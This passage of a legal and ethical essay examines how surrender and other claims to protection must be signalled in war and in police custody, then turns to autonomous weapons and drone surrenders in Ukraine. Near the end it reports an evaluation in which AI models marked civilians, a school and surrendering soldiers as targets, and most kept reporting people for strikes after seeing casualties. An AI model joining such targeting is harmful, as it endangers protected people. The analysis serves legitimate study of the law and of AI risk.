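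The rest of Article 41 supports this reading. Captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners because of combat conditions must release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. Jasutis and colleagues apply this to a platoon that has sent sixty prisoners to a building under four guards and then needs the guards back in the fight. The guards have to leave the prisoners there unharmed, even though the prisoners may well rejoin their own army. If the law accepts that risk with prisoners, it is hard to see why it would let a pilot kill men with raised hands to avoid the same risk. An American lawyer could answer that the provision on release covers only people already in the enemy's power, and the gun crew are not.

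The text also covers a gun crew who go back to their gun, since they lose their protection by committing a hostile act. The gun itself remains a lawful target, so a pilot may attack it even if the crew standing nearby might be hurt, as long as the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

Jasutis and colleagues have a weaker complaint about the manual's word "offer", which they think implies that troops are free to refuse a surrender. Although the ICRC defines surrender as a unilateral act, Buchan also calls it an offer, and he holds that the enemy is legally bound to accept a valid one. The American report on the Gulf War likewise states that an opponent may not refuse a surrender once it has been communicated.

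The two sides would often reach the same result. A pilot with a few seconds before he fires may be unable to see the gun crew's hands, and defenders under assault may be unable to tell one surrendering man from the attackers around him. In both cases, whoever fires is already excused under Buchan's second question. The disagreement matters when a combatant can see the surrender plainly and has time to hold his fire, but cannot take anyone prisoner.

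That happened in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, according to American military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The crew of an Apache helicopter radioed that two insurgents had got out of a truck "wanting to surrender". Headquarters relayed a military lawyer's advice that people cannot surrender to an aircraft and that the men were still valid targets. The crew then killed them. Buchan agrees with another scholar that the advice was "dogmatic and wrong". He thinks people on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they do so clearly enough.

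A defender of the lawyer could argue that a helicopter crew cannot safely land among insurgents to search and hold them. Some specialists take a middle position, that it depends on whether ground troops are close enough to capture the men. But the crew understood what the men wanted and had time to ask for legal advice, so they presumably also had time to wait.

Jasutis and colleagues have the better argument on the wording of Article 41. But the United States has not ratified the Protocol, so that wording does not settle the matter for it. Rule 47 has no feasibility condition either, but it is the ICRC's statement of customary law, and a government can dispute it. An American pilot could therefore follow his country's manual and still make an attack that an ally bound by the Protocol would consider unlawful.

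### Submitting to the captor

Surrender has to be unconditional. A soldier who will put down his rifle only if the enemy lets him keep his position is negotiating. He must also keep complying after the first gesture. According to the commentary on the Protocol, he would lose his protection if he committed a hostile act, such as resuming combat, trying to communicate with his own side or destroying equipment.

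Buchan reads state practice more broadly. He argues that a person who refuses a reasonable order to kneel, keep silent or stand still has not submitted to his captor's authority, and the captor may attack him. But a captor may not order people into danger or tell them to break the law and then treat their refusal as hostile.

It is hard for a frightened man to do what this reading requires, especially if he does not understand the language being shouted at him. Jasutis and colleagues repeat Buchan's test in an annex, but they are more cautious in a concrete example, where an unarmed soldier who has surrendered struggles while his captors restrain him. They conclude that the captors may use reasonable force to restrain him but may not "attack" him. That seems closer to Article 41, under which he loses protection for a hostile act, not for every failure to obey. If a prisoner pulls out a hidden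 weapon, his captors may use deadly force if they need it to stop him.

In another of their examples, forty soldiers lay down their weapons and walk towards the enemy's trenches. At fifty metres, twenty of them start to run. The runners may be attacking, or they may be running because their own side has begun shooting at them for surrendering. For Jasutis and colleagues, it matters whether anyone had told the soldiers to approach slowly. If the run is a trick, the enemy may fire on the runners, but must still judge separately whether the other twenty are genuinely surrendering.

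### The flag of truce

A white flag traditionally signals a request to talk. A commander might send an officer forward under one to arrange a pause for collecting the wounded, without intending to surrender. Articles 32 to 34 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, in the text that Oxford University Press reproduces, call this envoy a *parlementaire*. He must have his side's authority to communicate with the enemy and must come forward with a white flag. The enemy may not attack or capture him or any flag-bearer, interpreter, trumpeter, bugler or drummer who accompanies him.

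The enemy commander does not always have to receive the envoy. He may also take steps to stop the envoy from gathering information during the visit, such as blindfolding him. If the envoy abuses his mission, the commander may detain him temporarily. The envoy loses his inviolability altogether only if there is clear and incontestable proof that he used his privileged position to provoke or commit an act of treachery.

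A commander may therefore turn away an envoy but not a soldier who clearly surrenders. The flag of truce protects the envoy and his companions while they carry out their mission, but the troops who sent him remain in the fight, and he will rejoin them after the talks. Jasutis and colleagues add that the side showing the flag must stop firing, and that the other side should then do the same.

Many soldiers understand a white flag as surrender, but governments teach different meanings. Buchan found that Cameroon, Belgium, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a way to surrender. The United States teaches that it only signals a desire to negotiate, while Canada and Côte d'Ivoire teach that it does not necessarily mean surrender. The British manual gives the flag a single legal meaning, a request to communicate, but also states that in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual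 soldiers or a small party show it during fighting. The ICRC's definition of surrender includes raising a white flag.

From this disagreement Buchan concludes that waving a white flag is not a legally recognised way to surrender and that manuals that teach otherwise are wrong. This probably goes too far. Article 41 lists no approved gestures and requires only a clear intention to surrender. A lone soldier who climbs out of a trench, unarmed and waving a white cloth, has made his intention about as clear as anyone could. Buchan's conclusion is more convincing when the flag appears above a position that still has armed men inside.

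Buchan quotes an American military law textbook's account of an incident at the Battle of Goose Green in 1982, during the Falklands War. Some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took to be a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. What happened is still in dispute, but apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another was not. The shooting was arguably treachery if the men who raised the flag also fired, but not if other Argentines fired without knowing about the flag.

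A soldier who raises his hands commits only himself, but a flag over a position might cover one man or the whole garrison, and the lieutenant could not tell which. The lesson in the American textbook is that a white flag indicates only a wish to negotiate and that whoever raises it has to come forward. Requiring them to come forward is good advice even for an army that treats the flag as surrender. During the same war, the head of the British army's legal service thought that troops still under fire could stay where they were and tell surrendering Argentines to come to them, provided the order did not send the Argentines into crossfire. Argentines who refused would not have completed their surrender, and the British could continue to attack them.

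## People who cannot give the signal

A soldier knocked unconscious by a shell cannot raise his hands to surrender. If the law of war protected only those who signalled surrender, the enemy could lawfully shoot him. Article 41 therefore also protects a combatant who, in the words of the ICRC glossary, "has been rendered unconscious or is otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness", and so cannot defend himself.

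A wounded soldier who can still fight, such as one with a broken leg who can fire his rifle, remains a lawful target. On the usual reading of Article 41, a sleeping soldier is also a lawful target, because his defencelessness is not caused by wounds or sickness. Some lawyers would extend the article's protection to any combatant who is completely at the enemy's mercy, while others hold that an able-bodied combatant remains a target until he surrenders.

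A more general protection covers the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, including civilians. The ICRC casebook defines the wounded and sick by their need for medical assistance, so the category includes newborn babies and maternity cases. The shipwrecked are people in danger on the water because of a misfortune to them or their vessel. None of them has to wave or call out, but they must refrain from hostile acts, so a sailor who keeps firing from a life raft does not legally count as shipwrecked.

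Article 42 bans attacks on an airman parachuting from an aircraft in distress, and this protection also requires no signal. He can hardly surrender while hanging from a harness, and the enemy can tell from the state of the aircraft why he jumped. The ban applies even if the wind is carrying him back to his own lines, where he may be flying again within days. It does not cover airborne troops, who jump to fight.

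As with surrender, the attacker still has to be able to recognise that a person is incapacitated, which can be hard because a man lying still in a field may be unconscious or waiting with a rifle.

### Rights that a suspect must claim in words

American law on police questioning often requires the person who needs protection to claim it. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody may be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court required police to warn suspects in custody, before questioning them, that they may remain silent and have a lawyer present. *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981) added that once a suspect asks for a lawyer, police must stop questioning him until the lawyer is there, unless he restarts the conversation himself.

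Neither case settled how clearly a suspect has to ask for a lawyer. Some lower courts made police stop questioning at any mention of one, and others let them ignore anything short of a clear request. Most held that after an unclear request, police could only ask the suspect what he meant.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. United States* (1994) concerned a sailor suspected of beating another sailor to death with a pool cue after the man refused to pay a $30 bet he had lost at pool. Davis waived his rights and talked to naval investigators for about an hour and a half before saying, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." The agents asked whether he was requesting one, and he said no. They questioned him for another hour, until he did ask for a lawyer. A court-martial convicted him of murder, based partly on what he said in that hour.

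Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for five justices, held that after a suspect has waived his rights, officers may keep questioning him until he clearly requests a lawyer. They don't have to ask what an unclear remark meant, although she thought it would often be good practice. If unclear remarks also ended questioning, she reasoned, officers would have to guess what suspects wanted, and courts would throw out confessions when officers guessed wrong. She accepted that the rule might disadvantage people who fail to speak clearly because of fear, intimidation or poor language skills, but she regarded the Miranda warnings as their main protection.

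Justice David Souter and three others agreed that Davis should lose, because the agents had asked him what he meant. But these justices would have required agents to ask. Souter argued that this leaves the decision to the suspect, who knows what he wants, and would prevent only the confessions of suspects who, if asked, would have said clearly that they wanted a lawyer. He also cited research showing that people who feel powerless tend to hedge even when they mean something definite. Organisations of police chiefs, prosecutors and sheriffs had supported the same approach.

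Souter also rejected Davis's proposal that police should stop questioning after any ambiguous mention of a lawyer, because it could silence a suspect who wanted to keep talking.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to the right to silence in *Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010). Van Chester Thompkins was a suspect in a fatal shooting outside a Michigan mall. He read one of the warnings aloud but refused to sign the form. For two hours and forty-five minutes he said very little. He occasionally answered "yeah" or "no", said his chair was hard, and declined a peppermint. A detective then asked whether he prayed to God to forgive him for the shooting, and he said yes. A jury convicted him, and he received life without parole.

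A federal appeals court had found Thompkins's silence "a clear and unequivocal message", but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Thompkins could have ended the questioning by saying that he wanted to remain silent or did not want to talk. The Court also held that his answer about prayer waived his right to remain silent, since he had understood the warnings and nobody had coerced him.

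*Berghuis v. Thompkins*, a textbook supplement by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent. She objected that a suspect who wants to stay silent now has to speak. She argued that a suspect may sit quietly for a while as he decides whether to answer, but that a much longer silence can only mean he does not want to talk. If officers are unsure, they can ask, "Do you want to talk to us?" Thompkins's scattered replies make his silence more ambiguous than she allowed, which is a reason for officers to ask him, but the majority did not require them to.

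In *Salinas v. Texas* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court describes how Genovevo Salinas went voluntarily to a Houston police station and answered questions about the murder of two brothers. He was not in custody, so the police had no duty to warn him of his right to remain silent. When an officer asked whether his shotgun would match shells from the scene, he looked down, shuffled his feet and said nothing, then answered further questions. At his trial, the prosecutor told the jury that an innocent person would have denied involvement. Salinas was sentenced to twenty years in prison.

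Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, held that Salinas could not rely on the Fifth Amendment because he had not expressly claimed its protection. Alito reasoned that Salinas might have been silent because he was claiming the right, but he might also have been embarrassed, protecting someone else or trying to think of a good lie. Justices Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia cast the other two of the five votes against Salinas, but they thought he would have lost even if he had claimed the right.

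Justice Stephen Breyer, for the four dissenters, proposed three questions:

1. Can one fairly infer that the person is relying on the Fifth Amendment?
2. If that is unclear, does the questioner particularly need to know?
3. Even then, is there a good reason to excuse the person from saying so?

Breyer thought the inference was easy in Salinas's case. The police had made clear that Salinas was a suspect, he had no lawyer, and the question about the shotgun was an obvious attempt to find out whether he was guilty. Breyer also doubted that an express-claim rule would be simple to apply. He asked whether saying "Let's discuss something else" or walking out of the room would be enough. Alito replied that the rule had not proved difficult in practice and that Breyer's approach had problems too, since courts would have to decide when a movement such as shuffling the feet no longer counts as silence.

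### How clear is clear?

The case for a clear-statement rule is that the receiver knows what to do. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010), describes the Court's task as making legally consistent rules that officers can apply in the trying conditions of everyday policing. Alito emphasised that an explicit claim also puts the government on notice, so that it can dispute the claim or offer immunity in return for the testimony, and leaves a record made at the time. Without that record, a defendant could later invent a reason for his silence.

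But the rule has been less clear in practice than its supporters hoped. An Alabama court found "I think I want to talk to an attorney before I answer that" ambiguous. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Shabaz v. United States* reports that two courts found no clear request in the question "[A]m I going to be able to get an attorney?" In Louisiana, a suspect told police to give him a "lawyer dog", with "dog" as a slang form of address. Criminal Law Practitioner's *Invoking the Right to Counsel* (2018) quotes a judge who considered this too ambiguous to require the police to stop questioning him.

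Most listeners would have understood all three, because a suspect who mentions a lawyer in a police interview is usually asking for one. Kaiser and Lufkin's *Deconstructing Davis v. United States* objects that courts which ignore the circumstances of custody abandon the way listeners normally work out what a speaker means.

The listener in these cases also has a reason not to understand. Sotomayor suggested that police may avoid asking for clarification because the suspect might then claim his rights. *Invoking Counsel in the United States* (Cambridge University Press, 2024) also argues that interrogators steer suspects away from asking for a lawyer and that suspects do not recognise the strategy. Souter cited an Illinois case in which a man asked his interrogator to get a lawyer's business card out of his wallet. The interrogator told him it "wouldn't be necessary", and the court held that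 the man had not claimed his right to a lawyer.

Some state courts have given suspects more protection. An Alaska appeals court held that the *Davis* rule applies only after a suspect has waived his rights. Before a waiver, an officer who hears an ambiguous request may only ask questions to clarify it. In *Brian Edward Robinson v. State of Arkansas*, the suspect had said "I don't want to say anything right now", and the state's highest court asked whether his initial response had "indicated in any manner" that he wanted to remain silent.

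### People who do not respond to police commands

When a police officer shouts an order, the officer is the one sending a signal. A person may fail to respond because they did not hear or understand the order, or are too ill to obey it, and the officer may take this as defiance.

In September 2017, Oklahoma City police officers investigating a hit-and-run found Magdiel Sanchez, who was deaf, outside his home holding a metal pipe, and ordered him to drop it. Neighbours shouted that he could not hear. He kept coming towards the officers, according to police, and one of them shot him dead.

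Sureshbhai Patel, a grandfather visiting from India, spoke almost no English. A police officer in Madison, Alabama, stopped him on a residential street in February 2015 and threw him to the ground, leaving him partially paralysed. Two federal juries could not agree on a verdict, and the judge then acquitted the officer.

*Graham v. Connor* (1989), the leading Supreme Court case on police force, began with a medical emergency. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, was having an insulin reaction when he hurried out of a North Carolina shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Other officers thought he was drunk and handcuffed him, and he suffered a broken foot during the encounter. The Court held that judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Under this test, a person's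 deafness or illness helps him only if the officer knew of it or should have noticed the signs.

Disability law requires more of the police. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers state and local police forces, and its regulations require them to communicate with disabled people as effectively as with others and to make reasonable changes to their usual procedures. Written notes or gestures may be enough for a short exchange with a deaf driver, but an interrogation will usually require an interpreter. The Act would not have helped Patel, because not speaking English is not a disability.

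Courts disagree about how far the Act applies during a dangerous encounter. In *Hainze v. Richards* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it does not cover officers' responses on the street before they have secured the scene. Another appeals court held that it does apply, but that urgency affects which changes are reasonable. The Supreme Court agreed to resolve the question in *City and County of San Francisco v. Sheehan* (2015), in which officers shot a mentally ill woman after she threatened them with a knife. It then dismissed the question without answering it.

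A deaf driver can keep a card behind the sun visor to show an officer, much as a ship that cannot manoeuvre displays lights to warn others. The card is useful, but a deaf man standing in his yard probably won't be holding one. If the law made protection depend on showing the card, he would be worse off than if it didn't exist.

### When default protection is the better rule

Default protection makes most sense when the condition that makes a person need protection also prevents them from signalling. Unconsciousness is the clearest example. Fear in an interrogation room is a weaker one because many frightened suspects still ask for a lawyer, but it makes the people who most need a lawyer less likely to ask clearly.

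The receiver also needs some other way to recognise the situation, such as seeing a burning aircraft or a wound. Deafness often has no visible sign, so a legal default would not have helped the officers in Oklahoma City recognise that the man was deaf. But it could have required them to consider why he was not responding, and to use the time and distance they had to find out.

Whether a person must give a signal also depends on whether his reasons affect the protection. Alito accepted that a defendant need not claim the Fifth Amendment at his own trial, because he has an absolute right not to testify, whatever his reasons. In a police interview, Alito thought, the right depends on why the person refuses to answer, and only he knows that.

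Sometimes giving the signal is harmful. The Supreme Court has excused people from expressly claiming the Fifth Amendment privilege when doing so would have made them lose a public job or admit membership of the Communist Party. A field hospital is in a similar position if it leaves off its red cross because the emblem attracts attacks.

Finally, protecting people by default is easier to justify when a mistake does little harm and can be reversed. An unconscious soldier is no threat, and he loses his protection if he wakes up and starts shooting. Mistakenly sparing an armed, able-bodied soldier could get the attacker killed within seconds, so the law can require a clear gesture from the soldier. Ending an interrogation by mistake falls between the two. The police may lose a true confession, which Kennedy considered a significant burden on society, but the suspect can reopen the conversation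 if he wants to talk.

Souter's duty to ask is the best rule for the interrogation room because the police there have time to resolve doubt about what a suspect wants. Captain Korbely had perhaps a second to judge what a man drawing a pistol meant to do, while Thompkins's interrogators had nearly three hours. Souter conceded that officers could abuse the duty by asking "clarifying" questions that pressured a suspect to give up his lawyer. Requiring a short, fixed question, such as the one Sotomayor suggested, would make that harder.

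## Whether machines can recognise a surrender

Article 41 protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. The wording suits a rifleman, who can look before he fires. It is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. That person may be many kilometres away and unable to see the target when the weapon strikes, and the weapon has no legal duties.

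If the phrase covered only what the person could see when he activated the weapon, an army could escape the duty by making sure that nobody was looking. A soldier who raised his hands an hour later would have no protection, because nobody could have recognised his surrender before it happened. This narrow reading also fits badly with Buchan's view that a commander may have to use binoculars or night-vision goggles if he has them. If a drone's camera records a man with raised hands in clear daylight and the software attacks him anyway, his case differs from that of a man hidden by smoke.

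The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025 updated in 2026, avoids this problem by placing the duty earlier. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, but holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, the last moment when a human can judge whether it is lawful. Whoever activates the weapon must consider every strike it might make throughout the area and period in which it is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The surrender of some soldiers is an easily foreseeable change in a battle.

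The ICRC also argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. It makes this argument about harm to civilians, but the same reasoning applies to surrender. If an army had a remotely piloted drone available and its pilot would have seen an enemy's raised hands, the army should not be able to excuse the killing by saying it sent an autonomous drone instead.

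### Why a posture is not enough

The philosopher Robert Sparrow first examined the problem in detail in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), which covers the ethics but not the law. He accepts that machines can already tell a tank from a car, and that they might identify an enemy soldier by finding a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Recognising surrender is harder, because the machine must also work out what the soldier is doing, such as whether he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up.

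Sparrow thinks that even a machine that could do this reliably would not have solved the problem, because the actions that indicate surrender vary between countries and between types of unit. The machine therefore has to recognise intention, and Sparrow identifies three intentions in an act of surrender. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable.

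The third intention matters because surrender is a constitutive signal, or what philosophers call a performative act, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. The same movement may not be a surrender in another setting. A man with both hands in the air may be waving to his own side.

Some people also fake surrender. Sparrow points out that troops could easily exploit a machine that spared everyone with raised hands, by raising their hands whenever it came near and fighting again once it had left. This would be perfidy, but it might go undiscovered if the machine neither stored nor transmitted a recording. A machine that detected the trick would face a harder decision the next time, because the same soldiers might then really be surrendering.

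A flying weapon also cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thinks that soldiers who surrender to one may lawfully rejoin the fight if no troops arrive to collect them within a reasonable time. Armies that knew this might treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he thinks would be disastrous. He rejects a simple solution suggested by the American manual's feasibility condition, which is to hold that nobody can surrender to a machine that is unable to accept. This would remove the need for the machine to recognise surrender, but soldiers facing it would have no way to save themselves, and the law forbids ordering that there be no survivors.

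Human soldiers also miss surrenders, so it matters how reliable a machine has to be. Sparrow sets out three possible standards without choosing between them:

1. The machine does as well as soldiers actually do, including the careless ones.
2. It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check.
3. It is right almost every time, because a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all.

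The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends the first standard for telling combatants from civilians. Its appeal is that replacing soldiers with machines that make fewer mistakes would save lives. But the wording of Article 41 points to the second standard, because the test is what the attacker should have recognised, not what attackers usually recognise. An army that relied on the first standard would be judging its machines against other soldiers' negligence.

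Sparrow expected recognition to remain difficult for "perhaps the next several decades", partly because computer vision was then poor at identifying objects from a moving platform in natural light. That reason is much weaker now that general-purpose AI models can describe what people in a drone image are doing. His argument about context and deception has held up better, because sharper images do not show whether someone who appears to be surrendering is sincere.

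### When the person who launches can do the recognising

Sparrow makes an exception for weapons on a "tight leash", which have little time or freedom between launch and impact. His example is a torpedo that homes in on its target by sonar. If a ship signalled surrender while the torpedo was in the water, he writes, the ship's destruction would be a tragedy but not a war crime, as long as the ship was a lawful target at launch and had given no sign of surrendering. The torpedo does not need to recognise a surrender, because the person who fired it has already checked for one.

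A weapon on a "long leash" might be an underwater vehicle that hunts all military shipping across a wide area for months. Nobody has looked at the particular ship that it eventually sinks. One can still estimate the chance that it will hit a ship that has surrendered, and Sparrow takes seriously the view that a low enough chance is acceptable. But if a soldier owes reasonable care to the particular people he is about to kill, a low estimate made before launch may not be enough. Sparrow compares such weapons with anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines, which are legal although they cannot recognise surrender, but he concludes that the comparison does not settle the matter and remains undecided.

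The torpedo example suggests that elapsed time is not the main consideration. The American Mk 48 torpedo can run for up to forty minutes at maximum range, while a small drone searching a trench for someone to attack may strike within five. The torpedo is still the easier case, because a person observed its target ship and chose it. The drone's operator chose only a trench, and does not know who is in it or whether they are still fighting.

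### Signals designed for machines

If machines cannot read the existing signals, armies could agree on new ones. Sparrow considers a "surrender beacon", a device that would transmit an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. He finds it plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. It is much less plausible that every infantryman would carry one, and least plausible that insurgents would.

Even if armies can afford beacons, machines must also recognise raised hands as long as these still count as surrender. The beacon solves the problem only if it becomes the sole valid way to surrender to a machine, but then a soldier whose beacon is lost or has a flat battery cannot surrender to one. Sparrow regards it as debatable whether such a rule would be acceptable. Soldiers' lives would depend on having a working beacon, and those most likely to be without one are those whose position has just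 been shelled. A better rule would make the beacon sufficient for surrender but not necessary. Machines would then make fewer mistakes, and armies would still be responsible for the remaining ones.

Sparrow also examines ways to avoid the problem:

- **Human permission.** The weapon could ask a person before every attack. This works only where communications do, and autonomous weapons are attractive largely because they can operate when the enemy jams radio links.
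- **Attacking only units that are firing.** Someone who is shooting has plainly not surrendered. But enemy troops would soon learn to hold their fire while the weapon was overhead, which is perfectly lawful.
- **Using the weapon only where surrender is easy to recognise.** A submarine surrenders by surfacing or by underwater telephone, and a tank crew by turning the turret round and climbing out. Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly recognise these signals.

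He considers the last option the most promising, although it would rule out most fighting on land against infantry. It would also leave some doubt about whether a surrender is genuine, since a crew can climb out of a tank and later climb back in.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes the more general argument that critics of autonomous weapons define them too broadly and ignore how armies are actually developing and using them. This is a fair answer to anyone who would ban a ship's missile-defence gun because it cannot recognise a surrender, since the gun targets missiles, not people. The argument is less reassuring about weapons that search for people, because their targets may try to surrender.

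### The ICRC's case for a ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The treaty would also limit how long they operate and how large an area they cover, keep them away from civilians, and require effective supervision by humans who can switch them off.

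The difficulty of recognising surrender is a large part of the argument for the ban. The ICRC argues that because there is no single agreed way to surrender, the meaning of a gesture depends on its context, which only humans can reliably assess. A soldier laying down his rifle and one about to shoulder it may look alike in a machine's sensor data. Wounded soldiers, who may have been lawful targets seconds earlier, are even harder to interpret because they may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help.

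The ICRC adds that weapons that cannot spare people who are already out of the fight may, depending on how an army uses them, violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. It considers the danger greatest when the weapons are used in swarms or otherwise on a large scale, because they could then be expected to strike many such people.

The weak part of this argument is the claim that machines cannot interpret context reliably. The ICRC supports it by citing Sparrow's 2015 article, but Sparrow himself saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently sophisticated machine could not do what humans do. A ban based only on this claim would lose its justification if machines improved enough.

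The strong part of the argument is that whoever activates the weapon does not know whom it will attack, or where or when, and so cannot judge whether the target will have surrendered by then. Supporters of autonomous weapons could point out that commanders also send out soldiers without knowing whom they will meet, and trust their training. But each soldier has his own duty under Article 41 and can stand trial for breaching it. If a machine kills someone who is surrendering, the only person left to hold responsible is the one who activated it, who never saw the victim.

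The proposed ban would not entirely remove the problem of surrender, because tanks and warships have people inside them. A weapon that may lawfully target tanks can still encounter a crew who have climbed out and raised their hands. The supervision that the ICRC also demands would help, since a supervisor who saw the crew could call off the strike.

The ICRC says that its proposals reflect present practice, in which armies use autonomous weapons against objects and almost always supervise them in real time. The legal scholar Sari (2026) likewise finds that the targets so far have mainly been objects such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. However, he expects AI to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and environments.

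### Surrendering to drones in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have been surrendering to drones since at least 2023. In May of that year, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. The drone's crew, who were watching on video, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines. The drone carried the signals in both directions, but people interpreted them.

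Ukraine has also tried to reduce the need for interpretation. Its government's "I Want to Live" project has a hotline through which Russian soldiers can arrange to surrender. Under Ukrainian instructions, a soldier who has made contact can meet a drone and follow it to safety. People answer the hotline and watch through the drone's camera. The arrangement serves part of the purpose of a surrender beacon, because the drone's crew know that the soldier intends to surrender before they see him. He needs only a telephone, but a soldier who decides to surrender during an attack will hardly have time to use one.

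In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region without sending in any infantry. Its drones and ground robots carrying explosives attacked a fortified position. When another robot approached, the surviving soldiers surrendered, and a drone led them to Ukrainian troops. No Ukrainian soldier was there to see them give up, but operators were controlling the machines remotely and watching through cameras.

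These cases show that people can surrender to an aircraft, contrary to what the military lawyer told the Apache crew in Iraq. They also show that capture does not require troops on the spot, which weakens the argument that a drone can never feasibly accept a surrender. But they are not evidence that a machine can recognise surrender, because a human recognised it in each case. Nor does a human observer guarantee that a surrender will be accepted, since the Apache crew understood the gesture and still did not accept it.

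Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, published on 10 June 2026, that Ukrainian forces had tested ten drones in a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI, and killed Russian soldiers with no human watching or taking part in the decision. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim, and officially has no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

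If the claim is true, nobody may ever learn whether any of those soldiers tried to surrender. Small Wars Journal notes that drones without a data link may leave behind no operator logs or video. A court applying Article 41 would need evidence of what the attacker could have seen, but the only observer may have been a drone that destroyed itself in the strike. To show that such weapons do not attack people who surrender, armies would have to make them record what their sensors detect and find a way to recover the recordings.

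### What the Vals AI study measured

In November 2026, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, which directly examines how current models treat people with raised hands. The study used a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine with trenches, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. The researchers placed almost 200 camera views in it, imitating observer, bomber and kamikaze drones, and asked 14 models to mark the military targets in the images.

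The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой* that some of these soldiers had their hands raised. Sparrow predicted this error, since a man who has surrendered still has a soldier's body and uniform.

The study's most widely reported numbers do not measure how often this happened. According to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%. Any target counted, including a tank that was lawful to attack. A model could therefore score 100% by marking only tanks, or zero by refusing every request without recognising any surrender. The results also changed considerably when the task was presented differently. Vals AI states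 that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of war, so the study gives no error rate for surrendering soldiers.

The researchers tested the models on one protected building, using real satellite images of a school beside a military complex in Minab, Iran, which an American strike hit in February 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of the standard trials, while three OpenAI models never did. Antipov puts the figure at 6% for the older Claude Opus 4.6, so a newer model is not necessarily safer for this purpose. Because a school stays in one place, these figures are little evidence of how well a model would follow a person whose status changes in a second.

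Article 41 requires both noticing a signal and respecting it, and another of the exercises separates the two. Models reported whether people were visible in images from a survey drone. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then received an image of the result. After one such image, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro noted in its written reasoning that people were lying on the ground, then again reported a human below. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to continue, but only after eight reports had led to strikes. According to Antipov, the people hit included children and a surrendering soldier. The models could evidently detect the people, and in some cases what had happened to them, but most carried on with the task.

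The direct danger is limited for now. EconoTimes reports that Vals AI considers general-purpose models too slow, and too demanding of computing power, to guide a drone in live combat. The study did not ask the models to decide whether to strike. However, Vals AI warns that armies or armed groups could use such models to label large amounts of battlefield footage and train smaller targeting systems on the labels. If the labels mark men with raised hands as targets, the smaller systems will learn to attack those men.

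People may also use AI to suggest targets but make the final decision themselves. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' promises about fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from tools that already help armies select and prioritise targets. A person who approves each strike can respect a surrender only if he can see it. If the software shows him only a map with a marker labelled "enemy soldier", he cannot tell whether the soldier's hands are up. Armies that use such tools should therefore give the person approving the strike a current image of the target and enough time to look at it.

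## False signals and emblems that can be verified

A clear view of a man's raised hands does not show whether he means to surrender. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I bans one way of exploiting that uncertainty, which it calls perfidy. A fighter breaks the ban if he does all of the following:

1. He leads an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles that enemy to protection, or obliges him to protect someone else.
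2. He intends to betray that belief.
3. He kills, injures or captures an enemy by means of it.

The Article gives four examples: faking a surrender or a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce, faking wounds or sickness, faking civilian status, and faking protected status with the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state.

Lawful ruses such as camouflage and decoys may tempt the enemy to act recklessly, but they don't make him think he is facing someone the law protects. A pilot who wastes a missile on a wooden tank has no reason to doubt the next surrender he sees.

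### Where perfidy begins

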